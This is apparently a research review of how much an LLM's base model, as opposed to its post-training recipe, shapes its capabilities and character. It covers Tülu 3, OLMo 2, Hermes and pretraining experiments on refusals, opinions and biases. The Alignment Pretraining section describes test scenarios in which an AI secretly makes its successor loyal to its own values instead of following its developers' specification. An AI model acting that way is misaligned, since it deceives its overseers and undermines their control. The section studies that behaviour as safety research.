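Ai2 has published the SFT mixes it used on Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, so readers can compare them prompt by prompt. Because the Hermes 4 dataset doesn't seem to be public, outsiders have to rely on Nous Research's account that the Llama and Qwen versions were trained on the same text.

Outsiders can also repeat the training. For Tülu 3 8B, Lambert and colleagues ran SFT on 32 GPUs for 6 hours, then used 8 GPUs for 10 hours of DPO, 9 hours of reward-model training and 65 hours of RLVR. The total is about 860 GPU-hours, so a university group could plausibly repeat the process on a new base model. At 405B, the RLVR run alone took nearly 12,000 GPU-hours.

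Retraining without one dataset shows what that dataset contributes. When Lambert and colleagues left out the persona prompts, the 8B SFT model's IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6. On a similar test with 52 other constraints, its score only changed from 17.6 to 18.0. The persona data apparently taught the model to follow IFEval's constraints but did little to help it follow new ones. The comparison is flawed, though, because the persona prompts are 30% of the mix, so the model without them trained on much less data.

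### Closed pretraining data

According to Shi and colleagues, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 are the only open models released with complete data for pretraining, mid-training and post-training. The lack of complete data for other models limits even the cleanest base comparison, in which Qwen 2.5 7B beat Llama 3.1 8B by 17.9 points on MATH after the same SFT. Qwen's advantage could come from more mathematical text, worked solutions or leaked test questions in its pretraining data. Outsiders can't test these explanations by removing that material and retraining the model.

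Researchers can try to infer what a closed model trained on, for example by checking whether it predicts a text unusually well. Shi and colleagues tested 18 such methods on OLMo 2, where they could check the answers by searching the whole training corpus for matching runs of 13 tokens. The best methods scored 0.68 on average, meaning that, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, they would pick out the training text 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Curated mathematics problems were easier to detect than other text. But some methods' scores shifted by up to 0.42 when the texts inside and outside the training data also differed in other ways, such as their date, so such findings about Llama or Qwen need caution.

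Having the data for OLMo 2 but not for Llama still helps a little. It can suggest why OLMo 2 is good at something, but not why Llama is better at something else.

### Assistant-like data in OLMo 2

For the 7B model, Ai2 ran mid-training three times on 50 billion tokens each and averaged the resulting weights. About 40% of that mix was mathematics (20.8%), FLAN instructions (16.6%) or questions and answers from Stack Exchange (2.5%). The mathematics included the GSM8K training set and problems that GPT-4o had written for Ai2. Walsh and colleagues give these GSM8K scores:

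| OLMo 2 size | Before mid-training | After mid-training | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 3.3 | 43.8 | 68.3 |
| 7B | 24.1 | 67.5 | 85.1 |
| 13B | 37.3 | 75.1 | 87.4 |
| 32B | 56.2 | 78.8 | 87.6 |

At every size, mid-training raised the score more than all of post-training did, though the later stages had less room for improvement and the assistants were tested in a different format. OLMo 2 7B was 32.4 points behind Llama 3.1 8B's base model before mid-training and 11.0 points ahead afterwards, so the sign of the base effect for this pair depends on whether mid-training counts as part of the base.

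Very little data can produce such a change. In one trial, Walsh and colleagues took a 7B model that had finished the main phase of pretraining and trained it on about 200 million tokens of mathematics mixed with ordinary web text. Its score on 200 GSM8K questions rose from 28.5 to 63.5. The Hermes 3 dataset is about twice the size of those 200 million tokens.

Some of this material appears again in Tülu 3. The recipe's SFT mix has about 90,000 FLAN prompts, and its RLVR stage uses the GSM8K training problems. There may also be a larger overlap. OLMo 2's mid-training data includes about 220,000 GPT-4o problems, and Tülu 3 has about the same number of persona mathematics problems, which Ai2 made with the same model and method. If they are the same problems, OLMo 2 had already trained on nearly a quarter of the SFT mix. Walsh and colleagues don't say whether they are, but both sets are public,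 so anyone could check.

This makes the gains from post-training hard to compare. A small gain in mathematics on OLMo 2 may only mean that the base model had already learned from much of the same material. Character can also change before post-training. During mid-training, Olmo 3 7B became much more likely to give way to users.

Ai2 has released intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can directly test how much of the finished assistant depends on mid-training. They could apply the Tülu 3 recipe to an OLMo 2 7B checkpoint from before that phase.

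### How a Hermes dataset shaped OLMo's web text

Most of OLMo 2's pretraining text comes from DCLM, one of the two web collections that Hermes 4's DataForge also draws on. The DCLM team chose pages with a small classifier that scores how closely a page resembles examples of good text rather than randomly chosen web pages. Some of the good examples came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and the rest came from OpenHermes 2.5, an instruction dataset that Teknium, the Hermes reports' lead author, had published.

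Pages that scored above about 0.018 went into the main phase and supplied 95% of its tokens. For mid-training, Ai2 raised the threshold to 0.033, which kept about two thirds of the web text. It also applied a second classifier, which its makers had trained on more than 400,000 pages graded by Meta's Llama 3 70B assistant.

The classifier favours pages that read like answers in a Hermes dataset, though it doesn't add any Hermes text to the corpus. This could give OLMo 2 some of an assistant's style before post-training begins, so it is not quite a neutral base model for a future comparison of Tülu 3 and Hermes. The size of the effect is unknown. Pretraining two small models, one with this filter and one without, and then post-training both with the same recipe would help measure it.

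Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B assistant also influenced OLMo 2 by rewriting about 6.5 billion tokens of school mathematics for mid-training, some of it as conversations between two students. A trait that OLMo 2 shares with Qwen or Llama could come from that rewriting or from the Llama-based filter.

### What is known about Qwen and Llama

Alibaba has described a similar practice. *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), which covers the first Qwen models, says the company put instruction data into pretraining because earlier research had found that it helps models do tasks with few or no examples. Alibaba removed any instruction sample that shared a run of 13 tokens with its tests. For a later generation, *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists synthetic data among the pretraining sources. It also describes using Qwen 2.5 to clean up the output of a text recognition system, which yielded trillions of tokens.

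Even if Nous Research built Hermes 4 14B from Qwen3's base model and not from Alibaba's finished assistant, some of that base model's training text had already passed through an earlier Qwen model. Habits that look like a product of web text could come from that earlier model.

Meta released Llama's weights without the training data, so outsiders can't measure how much of that data resembles instructions. Llama 3 may also have had a final phase of pretraining on selected data, since Walsh and colleagues cite it as an earlier model that showed the value of changing the data mix during pretraining.

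### The same data or the same procedure?

With on-policy data, "the same recipe" can mean the same text or the same procedure for generating it. Ai2 kept the procedure for OLMo 2 and generated new answers, so the text changed. Reusing the Llama-based answers would have kept the text identical, but they would no longer have come from the model being trained.

New answers generated by each model can carry differences between bases into the training data. If one base model generates worse answers, GPT-4o will reject them more often, and DPO will push that model harder away from its own way of writing. Because the base model causes this difference in training, it counts as part of the base effect if the question is what happens when a developer applies the procedure to a new base, but not if the question is how two bases respond to identical text. The issue is greater in RLVR, where the model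 generates every answer.

### Should the learning rate stay the same?

Keeping the learning rate fixed makes the treatment easy to define and prevents a developer from giving one base more tuning attempts than another. But a rate that suits Llama may undertrain OLMo 2, and the result would then reflect the setting more than the base. Retuning the rate gives each base a fair chance but changes how strongly training acts on it.

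With η for the learning rate, the two approaches measure different quantities:

fixed: Y(A, r, η) − Y(B, r, η)

retuned: max over η of Y(A, r, η) − max over η of Y(B, r, η)

Suppose the scores are as follows. The figures are invented.

| | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | 60 | 57 |
| Base B | 52 | 58 |

Base A leads by 8 points at the low rate and trails by 1 at the high rate. If each base gets its better rate, A leads by 2.

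Lambert and colleagues at Ai2 tried two learning rates for DPO on the 70B model, each with two sets of preference pairs. The 5 × 10⁻⁷ rate scored 1.6 points higher than 2 × 10⁻⁷ with one set and 3.2 points lower with the other. The best rate evidently depends on the data as well as the base, so a developer who changes the preference pairs for a new base has a reason to retune the rate even if the new base would not require it.

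The results of retuning also depend on how wide a range of settings the developer tries. For DPO on OLMo 2 7B, Walsh and colleagues chose the highest of the five learning rates they tried, so a higher one might have worked better.

For benchmark scores, retuning seems the better choice, because people who use a base model want to know how good it can become. The choice is harder for character, because there is no best amount of hedging or agreement to tune for. A higher learning rate usually moves a model further from its base, so choosing a rate for its benchmark scores also affects how much of the base model's behavior remains. Ai2 left safety out of the average it used to compare DPO learning rates for OLMo 2, so the effect on refusals was a by-product of that choice.

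Instead of choosing between one shared learning rate and a rate retuned for each base, researchers could train both bases at the same four or five rates and publish every score. If one base scored higher at every rate, the choice would hardly matter for that test.

### Size, tokenizer, template and tests

Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B are close in size, but Ai2 estimates that pretraining the Llama model took four times as much computation. It also took about 1.6 times as much as pretraining OLMo 2 13B. On Ai2's ten tests, Tülu 3 8B, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B, is 4.2 points ahead of the 7B OLMo assistant and 2.8 behind the 13B one. The Llama-based model therefore leads when the models have similar numbers of parameters but trails when they are closer in pretraining computation, even though OLMo 2 13B used less of it than Llama did.

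The tokenizer can change how much an example affects training. Tülu 3 sums the loss over all tokens, so an answer may count for more if the tokenizer splits it into 120 tokens instead of 100. The tokenizer may also change how much text is lost from examples longer than 4,096 tokens.

The chat template, or prompt format, also affects scores. Lambert and colleagues trained Llama 3.0 on an early SFT mix with each of five templates, and average scores ranged from 51.6 to 53.0, with Llama 3's own template scoring lowest.

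The testing software can matter more than any of these. Lambert and colleagues give two sets of BigBenchHard scores for the same pair of 8B models, both with three examples in the prompt. Meta's assistant leads Tülu 3 by 71.9 to 69.0 in one set and trails it by 62.8 to 66.0 in the other. On a set of mathematics questions from DeepMind, changing the prompt raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B assistant from 21.2 to 54.7 and lowered that of a Llama model trained with Tülu 2 from 21.7 to 13.6, which widened the gap between them from half a point to 41 points. Scores from different reports are therefore a poor basis for estimating the effect of the base model, even when the test has the same name.

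### Seeds and selected checkpoints

Repeated runs give a rough noise floor. Across seeds, Tülu 3's SFT models scored 59.8 to 60.1 at 8B and 70.0 to 72.6 at 70B, which corresponds to standard deviations of about 0.13 and 1.3 points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 0.2 points at 8B and 1.9 at 70B.

A 2-point gap in the average would thus be convincing at 8B but unremarkable at 70B, although three runs are too few to estimate the variation reliably. Individual tests can vary more than the average, because their ups and downs partly cancel when averaged. If the errors on the 12 tests were independent and equally large, each test would have a standard deviation √12 times that of the average, or about 0.5 points at 8B and 4.6 at 70B. These figures cover only SFT. DPO and RLVR add more variation, and so would pretraining each base again.

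Ai2 chose the best SFT run at each size, and the best of several runs is expected to beat their average by an amount that grows with the number of runs. For three runs with normally distributed scores, the expected gap is about 0.85 standard deviations, or 1.1 points at 70B. The released 70B run is in fact 1.1 points above the mean of the three. Comparing it with a model trained only once would give it an advantage of that size.

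Selection continued in the later stages, where Ai2 chose the final Tülu 3 8B checkpoint by its MATH and IFEval scores, so those scores are probably slightly inflated. Some other runs reached 84.8 on IFEval, compared with 82.4 for the released model, but did worse on other benchmarks. Walsh and colleagues ran the final settings for OLMo 2 7B and 13B with up to four seeds, so the number of attempts also varied between base models.

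These problems make differences of one or two points between released models nearly impossible to interpret, but they don't cast doubt on the largest results, such as the 17.9-point gap on MATH or the 21- to 30-point gaps in refusals between Tülu 3 and Hermes 3.

### What each comparison holds fixed

The table rates the main comparisons by how well each one isolates the effect listed in the second column. A strong rating does not mean that the effect is large or that the test measures it well.

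| Comparison | Effect tested | Held fixed | What else varies | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT with one dataset removed | Dataset | Base, rest of the mix, tests | Amount of data | Strong |
| Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 after each stage | Training stage | Base and all earlier stages | Selection of checkpoints | Strong |
| Hermes 4 with reasoning on and off | Reasoning mode | Weights, tests | Length of output | Strong |
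| Assistants from different developers on one Llama 3.1 base | Whole recipe | Base, size | Every part of the recipe at once | Strong for the whole recipe, weak for any part |
| Tülu 3 SFT mix on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B | Base | SFT data, tests | Tokenizer, slight difference in size | Strong |
| Mu and colleagues: system-prompt training on four bases | Base | SFT data, preference pairs, tests | Tokenizer, sizes from 3B to 8B | Strong |
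| Shao and colleagues: one RLVR procedure on ten models | Reward and base | Prompts, settings | Size, earlier post-training of some models | Strong for rewards, fair for bases |
| Pyatkin and colleagues: rewards for obeying constraints on three families | Base | Type of reward, tests | Unstated size of OLMo 2, doubtful starting score | Fair |
| Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B Instruct | Base | Order of stages, nearly all SFT prompts, judge | Preference pairs, learning rates, tokenizer, selection of checkpoints | Fair |
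| Maiya and colleagues: one character in three assistants | Starting model | Method, teacher model, judge | Size, each maker's own post-training | Fair |
| Hermes 4 on Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 70B | Base | Main SFT dataset, number of steps | Size, learning rate, template, length control, possibly the type of starting checkpoint | Weak |
| Hermes 4.3 36B and Hermes 4 70B | Base | General method | Size, amount of data, context length | Weak |

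## What do controlled experiments find about pretraining's share?

Experiments that change only the pretraining text find that it can affect what a model refuses and which actions it chooses, even after identical post-training. The effect ranges from large to undetectable, depending on the trait, the amount of text and how late in pretraining that text appears. Stated opinions seem to depend more on post-training. Nearly all the evidence about character comes from models with 1 to 11 billion parameters, so the findings may not hold for the largest models.

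### The last 500 million tokens

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, trained on about 49 billion tokens, made copies of it, and trained each copy on a different set of 500 million tokens. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

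Every copy then went through the same post-training. SFT used 100,000 Tülu-style examples, some of which teach refusal. DPO used 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that rewards helpfulness. Lu and colleagues ran these stages with three seeds.

The experiment used three sets of harmful requests and counted an answer as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of ten phrases, such as "I cannot". After SFT, the web-text copy refused 89.5% of requests and the safety-text copy 88.2%. The two also scored about the same on instruction-following and general ability.

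The copies separated during DPO. To measure this, Lu and colleagues define erosion as the refusal rate a model loses after SFT, and protection as the erosion a copy avoids compared with the web-text copy. With R for the refusal rate and c for a copy:

erosion(c) = R(c after SFT) − R(c after later training)

protection(c) = erosion(web text) − erosion(c)

A model can end up refusing more than another because its refusal rate started higher or because that rate fell less. Erosion measures only the fall, which the table gives in percentage points.

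| Test | Erosion, web text | Erosion, safety text | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests only | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The safety-text copy started 1.3 points lower and finished about 7 points higher. The average protection had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points across seeds. But the seeds cover only SFT and later stages, so they don't show how much a second run of the 500-million-token phase would vary.

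Reinforcement learning had a similar effect, even though none of the rewards concerned safety. Lu and colleagues used GRPO to teach both copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 points in the safety-text copy. On a second arithmetic task, refusal fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively.

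A developer who tested the two copies after SFT would have had no reason to expect this. But the tests were not very sensitive. All the copies scored about 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing on four-option questions, so MMLU could not have revealed a difference in knowledge.

The losses are also much larger than under Tülu 3, where DPO lowered the safety average by at most 5.9 points. The tests differ, but Tülu 3's preference data also includes prompts from safety datasets. If a recipe erodes refusals less, the base model has less effect on how well they are preserved.

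### Which text helps, and when

Four other copies were trained on different text before they received the same SFT and DPO. Mathematical text and web text selected with a different filter gave no protection. Text about how AI models should behave gave almost none overall, although it contained more refusal phrases than the safety text. Copying those phrases is therefore unlikely to explain the safety text's effect.

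The result for synthetic educational text is harder to explain. This text partly protected refusals, and after DPO the educational-text copy's overall refusal rate was not statistically different from the safety-text copy's (p = 0.59). With three seeds, this doesn't show that the two rates were equal, but it weakens the case that only safety text can protect refusals.

The order of the training text matters too. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. Erosion on the three tests was 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points when the safety text came last, and 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points when it came first.

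The effect also fades when the text is a smaller share of all the training so far. The next table shows the protection from 500 million tokens of safety text at three points in pretraining. (These scores include some test prompts that overlap with the safety text, so the first is slightly higher than the average above.)

| Tokens before the safety text | Safety text as a share of these | Protection |
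|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 |

The middle result has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so the true effect there could be zero. At the 49-billion-token checkpoint, 50 million tokens of safety text still had a clear effect and 5 million had almost none.

For a fully trained OLMo 2 model, 500 million tokens of safety text is evidently too little. But each of Ai2's mid-training runs for the 7B model used 50 billion tokens, about 1.3% as many as pretraining. If a developer devoted a tenth of such a run to safety text, that text would amount to around 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, a range where the results are mixed.

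The main result held on Pythia-1B, from another family of open models. The web-text version's refusal rate fell by 25.3 points and the safety-text version's by 10.5. Their rates after SFT were further apart this time, at 84.3% and 79.6%, but the safety-text version again started lower and finished higher. Safety text also protected refusal on OLMo with a lower DPO learning rate and with human votes in place of UltraFeedback, although the human votes reduced the protection to 2.3 points.

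Refusals are part of a model's character, but the refusal habit protected here was crude. The OLMo copy with safety text also refused more harmless requests, and the two copies' answers differed at most weakly in harmfulness by a separate classifier's scores. The two Pythia versions over-refused at the same rate. Lu and colleagues also tested sycophancy and various persona traits. The copies' ranking on sycophancy changed with the scoring method, and the persona results showed no consistent pattern.

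The cause is unknown. DPO changed the parameters of both copies by almost exactly the same amount, so learning less does not explain why the safety-text copy kept its refusals. All of these models have about 1 billion parameters and most had very little pretraining, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect can occur than of how large it would be in a model people use.

### Pretraining on text about AI

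Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, come closer to running one of Ai2's recipes on several controlled base models. They pretrained four 6.9B models on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

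The test gives a model a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and must choose between following its developers' specification and secretly making the successor loyal to its own values. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action, in percent. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the first column but not those in the second.

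| Pretraining text | Scenarios in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The good examples had a large effect, including on scenarios they did not cover. The evidence about bad examples is much weaker. Each question appears with its options in both orders, so a model that picked at random would score 50%. The rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model chose less consistently, not that it learned to prefer bad actions.

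Tice and colleagues then trained all four models on Dolci, the successor to the Tülu 3 data, using the same SFT and DPO for each. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one pretrained with good examples. About 25 points of the original 36-point gap remained.

The base model's tendencies did not always carry over directly. After post-training, the model pretrained with bad examples chose the bad action less often than the one pretrained on ordinary web text. This may be because early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for later training to suppress. When the team added bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the harm persisted after post-training.

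Dolci's safety examples deal mainly with dangerous or toxic requests from users, not with deception or power-seeking by the AI, so post-training was unlikely to remove the difference. A recipe that targeted the tested behaviour might have narrowed the difference more. The post-training also left out RLVR.

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, good examples worked nearly as well when they were added late. With about 500 million tokens of them added in the last 1% of base training, the post-trained model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples appeared throughout. Those tokens equal only about 0.09% of the preceding text, a proportion at which Lu and colleagues found a small and uncertain effect on refusals. Tice and colleagues' documents resembled the test much more closely, which may explain the difference.

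This experiment measures character only through choices between two written options, and the models did not have to carry out the actions they chose. The documents made little difference to the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, in the base models. Stories with kind and loyal AI characters improved the models' choices far less than documents about specific dilemmas did. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so the team ran each version only once.

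*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares models that began receiving rewritten harmful text, warning labels and refusal examples after 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens. Starting after 20% to 60%, rather than at the beginning, often gave the safest models, both before and after instruction tuning. This fits the result that safety text does more when it comes last.

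*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) varies the post-training instead. Its models learned compassion for animals during mid-training. Across two datasets and two training methods, later training on helpfulness weakened this trait, while training on code preserved it. So how much of a base model's character survives depends partly on the subject of the post-training data. Tülu 3 and Hermes both mix chat and code, which could have opposing effects on such traits.

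### Swapping the instruction data between two bases

Experiments so far show that pretraining can have a lasting effect, but not whether it matters more than post-training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) compared the two by finetuning each of two base models on each of two datasets.

The base models were OLMo 7B (the predecessor of OLMo 2) and Google's T5 11B. The datasets were Tülu 2 and 350,000 examples sampled from FLAN. OLMo's assistant version had been trained on Tülu 2 and T5's on FLAN, so the team trained each base model on its usual data and on the other's. They used three seeds for each combination, which gave 12 models.

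They tested each model for 32 cognitive biases by comparing its answers to two versions of a question. In the neutral version of the anchoring test, for example, the model chooses what share of a budget to spend on a project. In the other version, it first answers whether the share should be more than 74%. In simplified form, the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. If a model chose 40% in the neutral version and 60% after seeing the 74% figure, it would score (60 − 40)/60, or 0.33. A negative score means the answer moved in the opposite direction from a typical person's.

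The table shows three of the biases, averaged over seeds. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, measured here on valid arguments. The framing effect is a change in the answer when only the question's wording changes, and the endowment effect is overvaluing what one owns.

| Bias | OLMo + Tülu 2 | OLMo + FLAN | T5 + Tülu 2 | T5 + FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
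| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Endowment effect | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |

Changing the base model makes a large difference to belief bias and framing, but changing the data makes almost none. For the endowment effect, the data matters a great deal on OLMo.

Itzhak and colleagues compared whole patterns of bias by treating each model's 32 scores as a point in space and testing whether the points grouped better by base model or by data. Their main measure, the silhouette score, is higher when models are close to their own group and far from the other, and its maximum is 1. The score was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by data, and 0.014 for random grouping. They concluded that pretraining is the main source of these biases.

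The ranking is convincing for these models, but a score of 0.104 means the groups overlap heavily. On average, two models with different bases were 12% further apart than two with the same base, compared with 4% for different datasets. Much of the variation came from neither the base nor the dataset. For example, one version of OLMo trained on Tülu 2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status-quo bias with its three seeds.

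T5 is also older and larger than OLMo and has a separate component for reading the input, so the "base" in this experiment includes the architecture as well as the pretraining text. To check the result on more similar models, the team analysed six assistants that others had made from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using Tülu 2 or ShareGPT. Grouping them by base was again better, at 0.096 against 0.014.

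Another concern is that the main experiment trained LoRA adapters instead of the whole models, which could leave more of the base model's behaviour in place than full finetuning would. The framing effect results give some reason for caution. The LoRA-trained OLMo models scored far higher than the LoRA-trained T5 models, but the order was reversed in the fully trained originals, with OLMo at 0.35 and T5 at 0.44. The Llama and Mistral check used full finetuning, so it is important support for the main conclusion.

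Cognitive biases are stable habits, so they are closer to character than to capability, although reasoning ability affects some of them. Neither dataset was designed to change them. A base model may have more influence over habits that post-training doesn't target than over refusals, which both Tülu 3 and Hermes target.

### Opinions after the same training

The result is different for opinions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 at 3B and 8B and Qwen3 at 4B and 8B on the same two SFT datasets, WildChat (also part of the Tülu 3 mix) and Alpaca (synthetic instructions).

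The team then asked each model 550 questions on 11 disputed subjects, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each question. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the subject. On a sample of 100, two of the researchers agreed with its judgment 92% of the time.

Models from both families moved towards the stance of their training data, often within the first tenth of training. Neither WildChat nor Alpaca was designed to teach opinions, but about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer from Llama 3B by 38 points. Training on Alpaca raised it by 1 point and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15.

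Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later preference training on UltraFeedback or Anthropic's HH-RLHF changes these stances very little. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take similar positions, so training on them provides little signal to change the model's stances. However, their results vary, and on climate change one method, SimPO, raised support by 27 points, which is not small compared with the effects of SFT.

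The choice of algorithm mattered more with 9,453 prompts the team built, each with one supportive and one opposing answer. When the supportive answers were marked as better, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15, while PPO did not raise it. Weakening PPO's penalty for moving away from the SFT model allowed larger changes.

This study is about character, and the agreement between two model families makes its findings more convincing. It shows that SFT can override whatever stance the base model had, but it doesn't show that the base contributes nothing. Bhatia and colleagues explicitly leave pretraining's role to future work.

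In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. These base models also appear in the Tülu 3 and Hermes work or are closely related to models that do. The researchers used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They varied the share of training examples that matched each group from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

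After training, the models usually exaggerated the imbalance. If 70% of the training examples match Democrats and the model's answers match Democrats on 85% of the questions where they match either group, the amplification is 15 points. Liu and colleagues tried SFT alone and four sequences that added DPO, GRPO or both. Amplification depended more on the sequence than on the base model, and it was lowest in sequences that ended with GRPO.

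This is strong evidence for that narrow task, because the base models came from three developers and the data was the same. But the training examples covered the test questions in different words, so opinions from pretraining had little chance to show in the answers. The models shifted less on questions outside the training data.

The order of training also mattered here. Some Llama models had sided with Republicans since the first stage, while others started out neutral and reached that position later. One attempt to override their answers had a flip rate of 2% in the first group and 10% in the second. As with the two OLMo copies, models with similar answers but different training histories reacted differently to what came next, though here the difference came entirely from post-training.

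### Does post-training only bring out what is already there?

A rival view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which style or format to use with people. Supporters point out that a base model can become a capable assistant after SFT on only 1,000 examples, after changes to a small fraction of its parameters, or with just a well-written prompt. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more training than that.

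Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides lack a common measure. They propose one: the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model. For task T, target score δ and model θ, this is

C(T, δ | θ) = the smallest length of P such that score(P with θ) ≥ δ

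The program can contain a prompt, added parameters or compressed training examples, all of which count toward its length. If a short program is enough, the model already held most of the information the task needs. No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so the team built many programs of different kinds and used the shortest that worked. Their figures are therefore upper limits on the length of the shortest possible program.

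The experiments tested SmolLM3 3B and Olmo 3 at 7B and 32B on mathematics, translation and instruction-following. Programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results on some tasks, but reaching the best scores from a base model could take programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, much shorter programs reached the same scores.

This result gives both sides some support, because pretraining made strong performance possible and post-training made it far easier to reach. The test measures only the length of the finished program, so even a short program can take a lot of computing power to find.

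Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured capability, so their result provides little evidence about character. A prompt of a few words can make a model refuse every request, so a habit can require very little information and still come entirely from post-training. Under the hypothesis that post-training mainly teaches style, tone should come from the recipe. But in the experiments on refusals and AI scenarios, changes to pretraining also affected how models behaved after an identical recipe, so the recipe alone does not determine behavior.

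For reinforcement learning, pretraining's share may depend on what the base model can already do. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes whether the model ever produces a complete correct solution from whether it can carry out each step separately. Reinforcement learning can make success more common if the model sometimes solves the whole problem, but there may be nothing to reward if it knows the steps and never combines them.

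Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. With 16 attempts per prompt, as in Ai2's GRPO runs on OLMo 2 32B, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. In the other 98.4% of cases, the model learns nothing from the prompt. If it solved the problem once in 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 15%.

Qu tested this idea with synthetic tasks on three small language models. Some models could perform every step reliably but did not improve, because they never produced a full solution during training. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough for reinforcement learning to bring large gains. This result is also about capability, and Qu could define the steps exactly because the tasks were synthetic. It is less clear how to divide a trait such as warmth or bluntness into steps.

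*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing the hypothesis on character. It compares base models with their finished assistants in seven model families, looking for directions in their internal activity that correspond to five kinds of moral concern. The base models already had separate directions for all five, and post-training altered them in ways that varied by family. A model that represents a moral concern does not necessarily act on it, so post-training could still determine how the finished assistant behaves.
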